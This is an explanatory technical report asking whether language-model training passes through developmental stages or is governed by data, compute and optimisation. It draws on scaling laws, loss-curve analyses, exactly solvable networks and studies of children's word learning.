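# Do AI systems develop in stages during training, or simply follow data and compute?

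## What the two views claim and how training works

Training starts with a neural network full of random numbers and makes thousands or millions of small automatic adjustments, until the network can translate, write code or take a position on a moral question. Researchers describe this process in two ways. Some think that a network passes through ordered stages towards a particular end, somewhat as a child does. Others think that the data, the amount of computation and the optimisation method determine what a network learns and when, so that "stage" is at most a convenient name for part of the process. If stages are real, someone who knows which stage a model has reached may be able to predict its next ability, or the next shift in its expressed values (the positions and preferences it shows in its answers). If they are not, forecasters would do better to measure data and compute.

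### The training loop

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A small language model has millions of them, and a large one has billions or trillions. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the parameters start out random and programmers specify only the general algorithm that adjusts them. Programmers do not enter the facts and grammar that the finished model knows.

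For a language model the raw material is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a sequence of tokens and at each position assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss, or training error, is the average negative log probability that it gave to the tokens that actually came:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

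Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $T$ for the number of predictions. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0. A network that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of $\ln 50{,}000$, about 10.8, and an untrained network's loss is close to that.

An algorithm called backpropagation then works out the gradient, which records for every parameter how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a short way downhill:

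$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L_{B_k}(\theta_k)$$

Here $B_k$ is the batch, the group of sequences that the model reads at step $k$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move. A rate that is too high makes the parameters overshoot, and the loss may rise sharply, while a rate that is too low wastes computation. Developers of large models use refinements of this rule that scale the movement separately for each parameter and vary $\eta$ over the run, but the loop is the same. The rule uses only the loss on the current batch and does not specify skills, stages or an end state. Any stages must therefore come from how the rule interacts with the data and with the network's architecture, meaning the layout of its computations.

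Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained 18 small models of 130 to 169 million parameters on a public collection of web text. Each step used a batch of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 524,000 tokens, and the full 4,000 steps covered about 2.1 billion. They saved 73 checkpoints of each model, which are copies of the model at different points in training. Researchers can use checkpoints to give the same test to a model at step 100 and again at step 4,000.

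The 18 models came from three architectures and six seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), for example, changing the seed changed only the starting parameters and the order of the data. The baseline model's average test scores across three seeds were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, while scores on a single grammar benchmark spanned a range of 1.6 points. *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 runs to an open model family to give ten seeds at each of five sizes, also found training largely stable, with some exceptions. So chance has little effect on a finished model's average score, but these results leave open how much it affects a narrower skill or when a skill appears.

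Developers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP. They usually divide the run into two phases. In pretraining, the first and usually the longer phase, the model learns to predict large amounts of text through the loop described above. In post-training, developers adjust the same parameters using demonstrations, human preferences or rewards to shape how the model behaves. Most of what researchers know about stages comes from pretraining, in models whose developers publish their checkpoints. *Logic Before Language* (2026) credits two such families, Pythia and OLMo, with making this kind of study possible. These models are much smaller than the strongest commercial ones, so findings about them may not apply to those larger models.

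### Change within a run and change between sizes

"The model suddenly learned arithmetic" can mean that one network failed at arithmetic at one checkpoint and managed it a few checkpoints later, or that a finished small model fails and a finished large model succeeds. A graph would show performance against training time in the first case and against model size in the second.

People confuse changes during one network's training with differences between finished models of different sizes, because compute increases in both cases. But a network with 1 billion parameters does not grow into one with 13 billion. Each point on a graph of finished models is a separate run with its own random start, so a jump between neighbouring points does not show that any single network changed suddenly. Comparing finished models will also miss an abrupt change if it happens early in training in models of every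 size.

The well-known 2022 claim about emergent abilities is that some abilities are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones and not predictable by extrapolating from the smaller ones. That claim is about model size, while claims about stages are mostly about training time. Some studies look at both. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recorded when a model first passed a fixed accuracy threshold on each of 91 simple tasks during training, then compared the order of the tasks across models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

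### Where the views part

Both sides accept that the starting parameters, the data and its order, and the update rule together determine each checkpoint, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. Neither side has to assume that models have an inner drive to mature. They disagree about whether describing training in stages predicts anything that describing it in terms of data, compute and optimisation does not.

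A fair test of whether stages add information compares them with what a forecaster already knows: the size of the model, the number of tokens, the rough make-up of the data and the loss so far. A complete specification of a training run determines everything in it, so no further description could add information to that. But nobody can work out the outcome from the specification without doing the training.

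The case for data and compute is that developers can measure and change both, and can already use them to make good predictions of how well a model will predict text. CSET notes that this ability improves smoothly with scale, even where scores on individual tasks are uneven. The case for stages starts from a limit of scaling laws, the fitted formulas behind those predictions. Scaling laws give the expected improvement in loss, but Liu and colleagues object that they do not predict which skills a model acquires or when. Many different changes inside a model are compatible with a smooth loss curve.

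Some findings fit both views. Michaelov and colleagues found the same phases of behaviour in every architecture, data set and model size they examined, which seems to support the stage view. They also found that three simple properties of a word (its frequency, how often it follows the words just before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context) account for up to 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities. A defender of the data view can reasonably answer that the phases appear because models learn word statistics in order of difficulty.

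The term "stage" comes to this debate from developmental psychology, mainly from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Lumen Learning's *Cognitive Development*, a teaching text, lists his requirements: stages always come in the same order, no child skips one, each significantly transforms the one before, and each later stage incorporates the earlier ones. The timing could vary. *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory* (Brainerd, 1978) quotes a passage in which Piaget asks for a "constant order of succession" and adds that children in New Guinea might grasp Euclidean geometry much earlier or much later than children in Geneva. He would be refuted if children somewhere grasped it before the simpler spatial ideas he called topological. By the same standard, a large model that learns everything sooner than a small one is not evidence against stages.

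Brainerd also argued that saying children do something "because they are in stage S" is circular unless the cause can be measured separately from the behaviour. Coghill's work on salamander embryos meets this test, he argued, because each step in the development of swimming goes with changes in the nervous system that an anatomist can observe independently. He argued that Piaget's stages did not meet it. For networks, the counterpart of the anatomy would be internal structure, which researchers in developmental interpretability look for. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) defines this field as the study of how a model's mechanisms form during training.

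The stage view of AI training bundles together three claims:

- The order is fixed: abilities or internal structures arrive in the same sequence in every run.
- The changes are abrupt: a lot happens in a short span of training.
- The process heads towards a particular end, whatever the route.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. Gradient descent that fits a straight line to data points will reach the same line from any starting point, given a sensible learning rate, and nothing abrupt need happen on the way. Two skills might each appear abruptly, within a few hundred steps, in an order that depends on the random seed. The phases that Michaelov and colleagues describe come in order but need not involve a jump. The models' predictions come to resemble the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, then of longer strings, and the earlier resemblances weaken as the later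 ones grow. Evidence for one claim is often wrongly counted as evidence for all of them.

### Four tests, tried on a child's first words

The rest of the text puts four questions to the evidence:

1. Does the order survive a new seed, a different size or a different architecture?
2. Does the order change when only the data change?
3. Does the end depend on the path?
4. Does knowing the stage improve a forecast?

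This report does not treat abruptness as a separate question, because a steep curve is weak evidence for either view. Children's vocabulary growth is an example. A passage quoted in *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* gives the usual timetable for English as first words at 9 to 15 months, slow growth up to about 50 words, and then often a rapid increase. McMurray (2007), in *Defusing the childhood vocabulary explosion*, showed that learning accelerates without any change in the learner if children learn many words in parallel and only a few of the words are easy. He simulated a learner with 10,000 words, most of which needed around 4,000 time steps. Every word gained one point per step, and the learner knew a word once its points reached that word's threshold. The learner knew only 1,481 words after 2,600 steps, then learned words much faster. Growth still accelerated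 when McMurray made each learned word hinder learning the next.

Braginsky, Yurovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Consistency and Variability in Children's Word Learning Across Languages*, describe first words as strikingly consistent from child to child, with words for people, social routines, animals and food. Their data, parents' reports on over 32,000 children in ten languages, link the order in which children learn words to what they hear and what the words mean. In English, more children know a word if it is frequent in speech to children or if it names something concrete. These children also hear similar things, which may partly explain why they learn words in a similar order. The same problem applies to language models. Liu and colleagues found an average rank correlation of .81 between the orders in which different models acquired skills, where 1 would be an identical order. That is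 high, but much of the text these models learned from is of the same kind, and the agreement dropped substantially when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score.

Comparing very different learners on the same task helps separate the effects of the learner from those of the task. *Disentangling the effects of cognitive development and linguistic expertise* (Snedeker, Geren and Shafto, 2012) followed preschoolers adopted from abroad, who start English with far more mature minds than infants have, for a year alongside children adopted as infants. Both groups began with single words, mostly nouns and social words, and in both, vocabulary size predicted when verbs, adjectives and word combinations appeared. The preschoolers did learn some words earlier in the sequence, including words for past and future and adjectives for inner states. The order therefore came mostly from the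 learning problem, because some words help a child work out others. Snedeker and colleagues call this explanation contingent acquisition, in contrast to a developmental explanation, in which the learner's own maturing sets the pace. Networks may also learn this way, which would produce a real, repeatable order without a timetable inside the learner.

A fixed order can also be an artefact of the tests. No child can multiply before being able to add, since multiplication is repeated addition, and Brainerd argued that many of Piaget's sequences were of this type. The same objection applies to some of the tasks in Liu and colleagues. One task is to give a verb's "-ing" form in capital letters, and it would be surprising if models mastered that before they could either form the "-ing" or capitalise a word. A fixed order is better evidence for stages when none of the skills is part of another.

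The order in which children learn words shifts when only the data changes. Children learning Mandarin or Korean, where speakers often drop the object noun, produce more verbs early on than children learning English. Snedeker and colleagues report the reply that nouns still come early in every language relative to how often children hear each kind of word. The claim that children learn nouns earlier than their frequency would suggest therefore holds across languages, but the claim that they learn nouns before verbs does not. Researchers have to word a proposed stage exactly before they run the experiment, because otherwise its defenders can always switch to a description that fits the results.

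The adopted children also illustrate how the outcome of learning can depend on data. They arrive with one language, appear to lose it quickly, and become fluent in English, ending up much like children who grew up speaking it. They learn English because their new families speak it. An outcome that doesn't depend on the learning path may still depend entirely on the data, so someone who claims that AI training converges on particular values needs to say whether that holds only across different training paths or also across different data.

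A chart of milestones by age would predict a newly adopted preschooler's progress badly, while a count of the words she knows would predict it well. This supports measuring progress by what the learner has already learned instead of by elapsed time. But the count is a smooth running total, much like a network's loss, so its success doesn't yet support the idea of stages. For that, knowing that she is "in the one-word stage" would have to improve on the forecast from the count alone.

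## How loss depends on model size, data and compute

The best evidence for the data-and-compute view is that researchers can predict a language model's loss from its size, the amount of training data and the amount of compute, which they choose before training starts. They can do this without knowing what stage the model has reached or whether it develops in stages.

### Power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a wide range of transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and word positions, and the datasets held between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When only one factor was limiting a model, its loss followed a power law in that factor:

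$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076},\qquad L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095},\qquad L(C)=\left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of tokens in the data, and $C$ the compute, assuming the developer uses it efficiently. The fitted constants $N_c$ ($8.8\times10^{13}$ parameters), $D_c$ ($5.4\times10^{13}$ tokens) and $C_c$ (about $2.7\times10^{28}$ FLOP) depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents matter more. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, at any model size. Halving the loss through size alone would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

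The layout of the network mattered surprisingly little. A model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 narrower ones.

Kaplan and colleagues also fitted the loss during a run, after $S$ training steps (adjusted for batch size):

$$L(N,S)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.077}+\left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

The first term is the loss a model of that size would reach if trained indefinitely, and the second is the part that more training would still remove. $S_c$ is about 2,100 steps. One set of constants fitted models of all sizes fairly well, so someone could extrapolate the early part of a run to roughly predict the loss much later.

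Kaplan and colleagues then tested their models on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia. A model's loss on these depended almost entirely on its loss on ordinary web text. It made no difference whether a smaller model had reached that loss near the end of training or a larger one had reached it partway through. This counts against the idea that a late stage of training adds something that the loss does not show, although the test measured only how well the models predicted text, not particular skills.

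The fit to the training curves leaves out the first 3,000 steps, about 1.6 billion tokens, when the learning rate was still rising. Michaelov and colleagues found their phases of behaviour in runs that lasted only 4,000 steps, with batches of the same size. So the smooth formula omits most of the period in which they saw the models' behaviour change.

### A formula with a floor

A pure power law would eventually bring the loss down to zero, which is impossible because text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues knew their trends had to level off, and calculated that the trends for data and compute would contradict each other at around $10^{24}$ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten.

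Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with a floor. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- $E=1.69$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself.
- $A/N^{\alpha}$, with $A=406.4$ and $\alpha=0.34$, is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters.
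- $B/D^{\beta}$, with $B=410.7$ and $\beta=0.28$, is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens for a limited number of steps.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, this gives

$$L=1.69+\frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}}\approx1.69+0.083+0.163\approx1.94$$

A model with a loss of 1.94 gives the correct next token a probability of about 14% on average (geometric mean). An ideal predictor would give it about 18%.

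Hoffmann and colleagues built this model, Chinchilla, to test their predictions. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, so Chinchilla needed about $5.9\times10^{23}$ FLOP. Gopher, an earlier model, used about as much compute, but had four times the parameters and roughly a quarter of the data. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla did predict text better than Gopher on every part of a large, varied collection. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla's larger dataset may have contained more of the test text. They also had only these two runs to compare at that scale.

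Hoffmann and colleagues disagreed with the earlier work about how to use additional compute. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both by a factor of about 3.2. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues had used a schedule of one fixed length and measured the loss partway through, when the learning rate is still high and the loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to end there. For anyone studying stages, this means that a checkpoint at 10 billion tokens in a longer run is not equivalent to a finished model trained on 10 billion tokens, even if the two have the same size and data.

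### Correcting the constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from a published graph by reading the position and colour of each dot. The published formula fitted these points badly, partly because of rounding. Shortening $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 increases the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as the original authors confirmed. Confidence intervals as narrow as those reported would have required around 600,000 training runs.

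The new fit changes Chinchilla's predicted loss only slightly, but it divides that loss differently:

| Part of Chinchilla's predicted loss | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, $E$ | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Limited size, $A/N^{\alpha}$ | 0.083 ($A=406.4$, $\alpha=0.34$) | 0.081 ($A=482.01$, $\alpha=0.3478$) |
| Limited data, $B/D^{\beta}$ | 0.163 ($B=410.7$, $\beta=0.28$) | 0.075 ($B=2085.43$, $\beta=0.3658$) |
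| Total | 1.94 | 1.97 |

Under the formula's original constants, limited data adds about twice as much to Chinchilla's loss as limited model size does, but under the corrected constants the two add about the same amount. A formula can therefore give nearly the right total loss for one model while being wrong about what would improve that model.

The correction also removed an inconsistency. The original constants implied that a developer with Chinchilla's budget should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20, in line with their two other methods of estimation. The corrected constants give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives how the best ratio changes with compute:

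$$\frac{D}{N}\propto C^{\frac{\alpha-\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, the exponent is close to zero, so the best ratio hardly changes as models grow. With the corrected values, the exponent is about −0.025.

### Whole loss curves

The Hoffmann formula predicts where a run ends. But two models could end at their predicted losses after very different histories, one improving steadily and the other in bursts. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, looked at the whole history. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on sequences of image data and on records of chess games, and gave each model the amount of data that makes the best use of its compute. Then they rescaled every loss curve:

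$$\ell(x)=\frac{L(x\,t^{*})-L_0}{L(t^{*})-L_0}$$

Here $t^{*}$ is the full length of the run, $x$ is the fraction of the run completed, and $L_0$ is the estimated loss floor. After this rescaling, the curves of small and large models almost coincided. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, the differences between model sizes were smaller than the normal variation between random seeds for up to the last half of the run.

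The power laws explain why this happens. Suppose the loss is $L_0+t^{-\mu}+p^{-\nu}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens so far and $p$ the number of parameters. Minimising it for a fixed amount of compute gives $\mu t^{-\mu}=\nu p^{-\nu}$. At the end of an efficient run, then, the part of the loss due to limited training and the part due to limited size are in the same proportion for every model. Dividing by the final value cancels the model size:

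$$\ell(x)=\frac{r\,x^{-\mu}+1}{r+1},\qquad r=\frac{\nu}{\mu}$$

The cancellation fails if the designers choose the amount of data badly. When Qiu and colleagues let the training length grow too fast with model size on the chess data (an exponent of 1.2 instead of 1.02), the curves separated visibly, even though the final losses were only slightly worse.

Some of the close agreement comes from the method, because dividing each curve by its own final value forces all the curves to meet at the end and cancels some of the random variation before that. But this cannot explain why they have the same shape earlier.

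Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found the same pattern in ordinary language models, including a family with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The curves matched if the developers kept three things the same across sizes:

- the number of training tokens per parameter;
- the learning-rate schedule;
- the fraction of the run over which the optimiser, the program that updates the parameters, in effect averages its updates.

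The loss curves of Meta's Llama-2 models do not match, because their developers varied model size and compute. When models' loss curves do match, the shared curve can help detect faults in training. While a 1.8-billion-parameter model was training, comparison with the shared curve revealed a numerical fault well before the ordinary loss curve began to rise.

Matching loss curves across model sizes provide evidence about change during a run, which final losses cannot. If larger models had a burst of learning that smaller ones missed or had at a different point in the run, their curves would not match, provided the burst was big enough to affect the average loss. A shared curve could also mean that the models develop through the same stages. But developers can change its shape by changing the training settings. Each learning-rate schedule produces its own shared shape, and the steep drop near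 the end of many runs disappears if the learning rate stays constant. A late fall in the loss that looks like a new stage may only be the result of the developer lowering the learning rate.

*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares training runs that had the same effective learning rate, an adjusted measure, but whose actual learning rates rose, fell or stayed constant. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the loss curves differed by only 0.002 on average.

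### Where the laws bend or fail

The formula counts repeated tokens the same as new ones. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on less than one full pass through their data, so their results are little evidence about repetition. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) covers models of 101 to 539 million parameters trained on mixtures that included a limited pool of text in German, French or Swahili, or about mathematics. With a large pool, the loss on new text of the same kind fell steadily. With a small pool that made up much of the mixture, the loss fell and then rose again, because the models were fitting the particular texts that were repeated. The Hoffmann formula can't describe this rise, because its predicted loss always falls as $D$ grows.

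The formula has no term for data quality, which can affect the predicted loss only through constants fitted to a particular dataset. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to results from C4, a public collection of web pages, and obtained a floor of 1.87 and an exponent of 0.353 for both size and data. With those constants, a model of Chinchilla's size and training length would have a loss of about 2.02. A higher loss on C4 than on another dataset wouldn't make it a worse model, because it would be predicting different text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the data are of higher quality.

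A different training method changes the constants too. Diffusion language models write by repeatedly filling in or revising a whole passage instead of adding one token after another. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the same formula fits them, with similar exponents, but that they should use 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Chinchilla's rule recommends, with a correspondingly smaller model.

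Even with the method unchanged, the formula describes existing runs better than it predicts much larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits the original Chinchilla data well when fitted to all of it. When fitted only to the smaller runs, it predicted the larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute widened. Researchers have not settled on a replacement. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of the Kaplan and Hoffmann versions. In one test, it reduced the error on the most distant predictions from 9.82 to 1.57 in the paper's units. In another test on the same collection of runs, it reduced the error only from 2.46 to 2.32.

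In their original results, Kaplan and colleagues found a small but visible lump in the trend of loss against compute where the best models went from one layer to two, and they left the one-layer models out of the fit. The lump comes from comparing finished models rather than following one model through training, but it shows that a change in what a network can compute is sometimes large enough to disturb the average loss.

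All these laws concern pretraining. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that improvements in AI systems increasingly come from post-training and from letting models use more computing power while they answer, although larger pretraining runs still help. They think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down or level off (for example, because of shortages of data or energy), continue at its current pace, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. A reliable formula for pretraining loss would not be enough to predict which of these will happen.

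### What an average leaves out

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most skills affect only a few of them. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a skill such as carrying a digit in a sum, and the probability a model gives the correct token rises from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by $\ln 90$, about 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing the random seed shifts the loss by about 0.02, more than four times as much. A model could therefore acquire the whole skill within a few steps without a noticeable change in the loss curve. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

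Two models with the same average loss can also be good at different things, and the average doesn't show where they differ. When Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older architecture, the LSTMs did just as well on tokens near the start of a passage but worse on later ones, where a model has more preceding text to use.

A smooth loss curve may be made up of many separate thresholds. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) proposes that a model can use information from a word further back only after it has seen enough data, and that the amount required depends on the distance. When the researchers rescaled the loss curves for different context lengths by these thresholds, the curves roughly coincided. On this account, the statistics of the text determine the order in which a model learns.

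Loss may still be a good measure of overall progress. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same mix of data have similar abilities across a wide variety of tasks when their loss is the same, even if they differ in size, length of training or architecture. But the relation between loss and ability varies greatly from task to task, and on some tasks a lower loss does not always bring a better score. To predict a model's abilities from its expected loss, a forecaster therefore needs to know what similar models, trained on similar data, could do at that loss.

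## Why gradient descent learns some things before others

The average loss does not show which skills a network learns first, but for one very simple kind of network, researchers can calculate the order exactly. The result looks a lot like development in stages, even though the calculation uses only the data, the starting parameters and gradient descent.

### A network with an exact solution

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied a network that learns facts about living things. Given an item, such as a canary, the network should output its properties, such as being able to fly. The network multiplies the input by one table of parameters, also called weights, and the result by a second table. A single table could represent the same facts, so the second one changes only how the network learns them.

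The singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the correlations between items and properties into separate patterns, each with a strength $s$. For a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, a strong pattern separates the animals from the plants, because that distinction explains more of the data than any finer one. Weaker patterns separate the canary from the salmon and the rose from the oak.

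Let $a$ be the size of one pattern in the network's output. It starts at a small value $a_0$ and should end at $s$. In between, it follows

$$\frac{da}{dt}=\frac{2}{\tau}\,a\,(s-a)$$

where $\tau$ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. The factor $a$ appears because the gradient for each table contains the other table's weights. While both sets of weights are close to zero, neither can change much. The factor $(s-a)$ stops the growth once the network has learned the pattern. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

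$$a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0}$$

Setting $a=s/2$ gives the time at which the network has learned half the pattern:

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)$$

Suppose that both patterns start at $a_0=0.001$, and that the animal–plant pattern has strength 4 and the bird–fish pattern strength 1.

| Share of the pattern learned | Strength 4 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
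| 10% | $0.76\tau$ | $2.35\tau$ |
| 50% | $1.04\tau$ | $3.45\tau$ |
| 90% | $1.31\tau$ | $4.55\tau$ |

At $2\tau$ the network has learned more than 99.9% of the difference between animals and plants but only about 5% of the difference between birds and fish. Anyone testing it then would probably say it was in an "animals and plants" stage. Smaller starting weights make the steps look sharper because they delay each rise without lengthening it. With $a_0$ at one millionth, the weaker pattern doesn't reach the halfway point until $6.91\tau$, but its rise from 10% to 90% still takes $2.2\tau$.

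A network with only one table, trained on the same data, has no stages. It learns half of every pattern by about $0.69\tau$, whatever the pattern's strength.

Swapping the two strengths in the data would swap the two columns of the table, and the network would learn about birds and fish first. Saxe and colleagues describe a more natural case, in which middle-level categories such as birds and fish differ sharply enough that their patterns become stronger than the broader ones, and the network learns them faster.

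The network also makes a systematic mistake. After it has learned about animals but before it can tell birds from fish, its estimate that a salmon can fly goes up, and later it comes down again. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children's belief that worms have bones. The estimate is the sum of three patterns, and the network learns the two that push it up before the one that pushes it down. A psychologist might well take the resulting temporary error as the mark of a stage.

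Brainerd objected that Piaget's stages had no cause that anyone could measure separately from the behaviour. The strength $s$ is such a cause, since a researcher can calculate it from the data before training starts. This network therefore has real stages, and data and optimisation fully explain them. So finding ordered, abrupt steps in training can't refute the data-and-compute view.

The exact solution holds only if the starting weights and the learning rate are small and the inputs are nearly uncorrelated with each other. Saxe and colleagues add in the published version of the paper that correlated inputs can speed up or slow down learning.

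### Plateaus, drops and staircases

Training is like walking downhill across a landscape whose height is the loss. A saddle point is level ground that falls away in at least one direction, like the top of a mountain pass. The two-table network is at a saddle point when all its weights are zero. If training starts near that point, the loss barely changes for a long time, drops quickly, and then levels off near another saddle point, where the network has learned one pattern but none of the weaker ones. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle learning.

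*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) reports that the wait near each saddle grows logarithmically as the starting weights shrink, while the move to the next saddle takes a roughly constant time. As the starting weights approach zero, a pattern's arrival time becomes inversely proportional to its strength. A pattern of strength 4 would then arrive four times as early as one of strength 1, compared with 3.3 times in the example above.

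*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proves that the best solution for a small network is also a point of zero gradient in any larger network of the same design, because the additional units can copy existing ones or output zero. A large network can therefore behave for a while as if it had one working unit, then two, then three. A solution is simple, in this precise sense, if it needs few units. Depending on the architecture, a unit might be a single neuron or an attention head, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens to use.

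They found two different causes of the steps. In linear networks, the steps occur because some patterns in the data are stronger than others, as in the example above. In a second family of networks, which includes a simplified form of attention, they occur because the random starting weights give some units a head start. The scale of the starting weights also matters, and the same architectures can learn smoothly, with no plateaus, from a different starting point.

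Less has been proved about more realistic networks. The result about zero-gradient points covers many architectures, but Zhang and colleagues work out the movement between saddles in detail only for two-layer linear and quadratic networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) analyses the escape from the first saddle in deeper networks that use ReLU, a common nonlinear function, and relies on earlier experiments for evidence of later plateaus. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes a proof for all of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem. Nobody has proved that a working language model learns this way.

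Order can also arise because learning one thing makes another easier to find. Suppose that each input is a list of 100 numbers, all either $+1$ or $-1$, and compare two functions that a network might have to learn:

$$f=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3,\qquad g=x_1x_2x_3$$

In $f$, the first number alone is correlated with the answer, so the network can find it first. Once the network uses $x_1$, the second number becomes easy to find, and then the third. Functions like $f$ are called staircases. In $g$, no single number or pair is correlated with the answer, so the network has to find all three at once.

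*SGD Learning on Neural Networks* measures this difference with a quantity called the leap, which is 1 for $f$ and 3 for $g$. It conjectures that, with $d$ input numbers, training time grows roughly as $d^{\max(\text{leap},\,2)}$. For 100 numbers, this gives about 10,000 for $f$ and 1,000,000 for $g$. The proof covers only a class of functions on two-layer networks, with idealised data and some technical assumptions about the training.

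A staircase avoids one of Brainerd's objections to Piaget. A network can compute $x_1x_2x_3$ without ever giving $x_1$ as an answer, so the definition of the final skill doesn't require it to learn the other terms first. It learns them first because they shorten the search. Snedeker and colleagues proposed the same kind of explanation for the adopted children, whose first words helped them work out later ones. If the conjecture is right, removing the first two terms from the data should make the third take about 100 times as long to learn.

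### Simple statistics first

Researchers can sort the statistics of real images by complexity. The simplest describe each pixel on its own, such as its average brightness. The next describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and more complex ones involve three or more pixels. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) reports an experiment with a series of artificial datasets, each imitating real data more closely than the last. Early in training, networks trained on the artificial data did about as well on real data as networks trained on real data.

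Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed this experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. In one test, they adjusted the pixels of an image so that their individual statistics matched those of another class. A Pekinese with the pixel statistics of a goldfish still looks like a dog to a person, with slightly redder fur. Between about step 16 and step 4,096, the networks tended to put such images in the class whose pixel statistics they had been given, most often around step 512. Later in training, they stopped.

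Belrose and colleagues offer an informal plausibility argument rather than a proof. At the start of training, the simpler statistics account for far more of the loss, so gradient descent reduces that part of the loss first, and the rest once little of that part remains.

They also tested Pythia language models on artificial text that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens or token pairs. The models' loss on this text fell, rose and then fell again. The rise fits the phases Michaelov and colleagues saw. The second fall came from in-context learning, in which a model picks up the regularities of a text while processing it.

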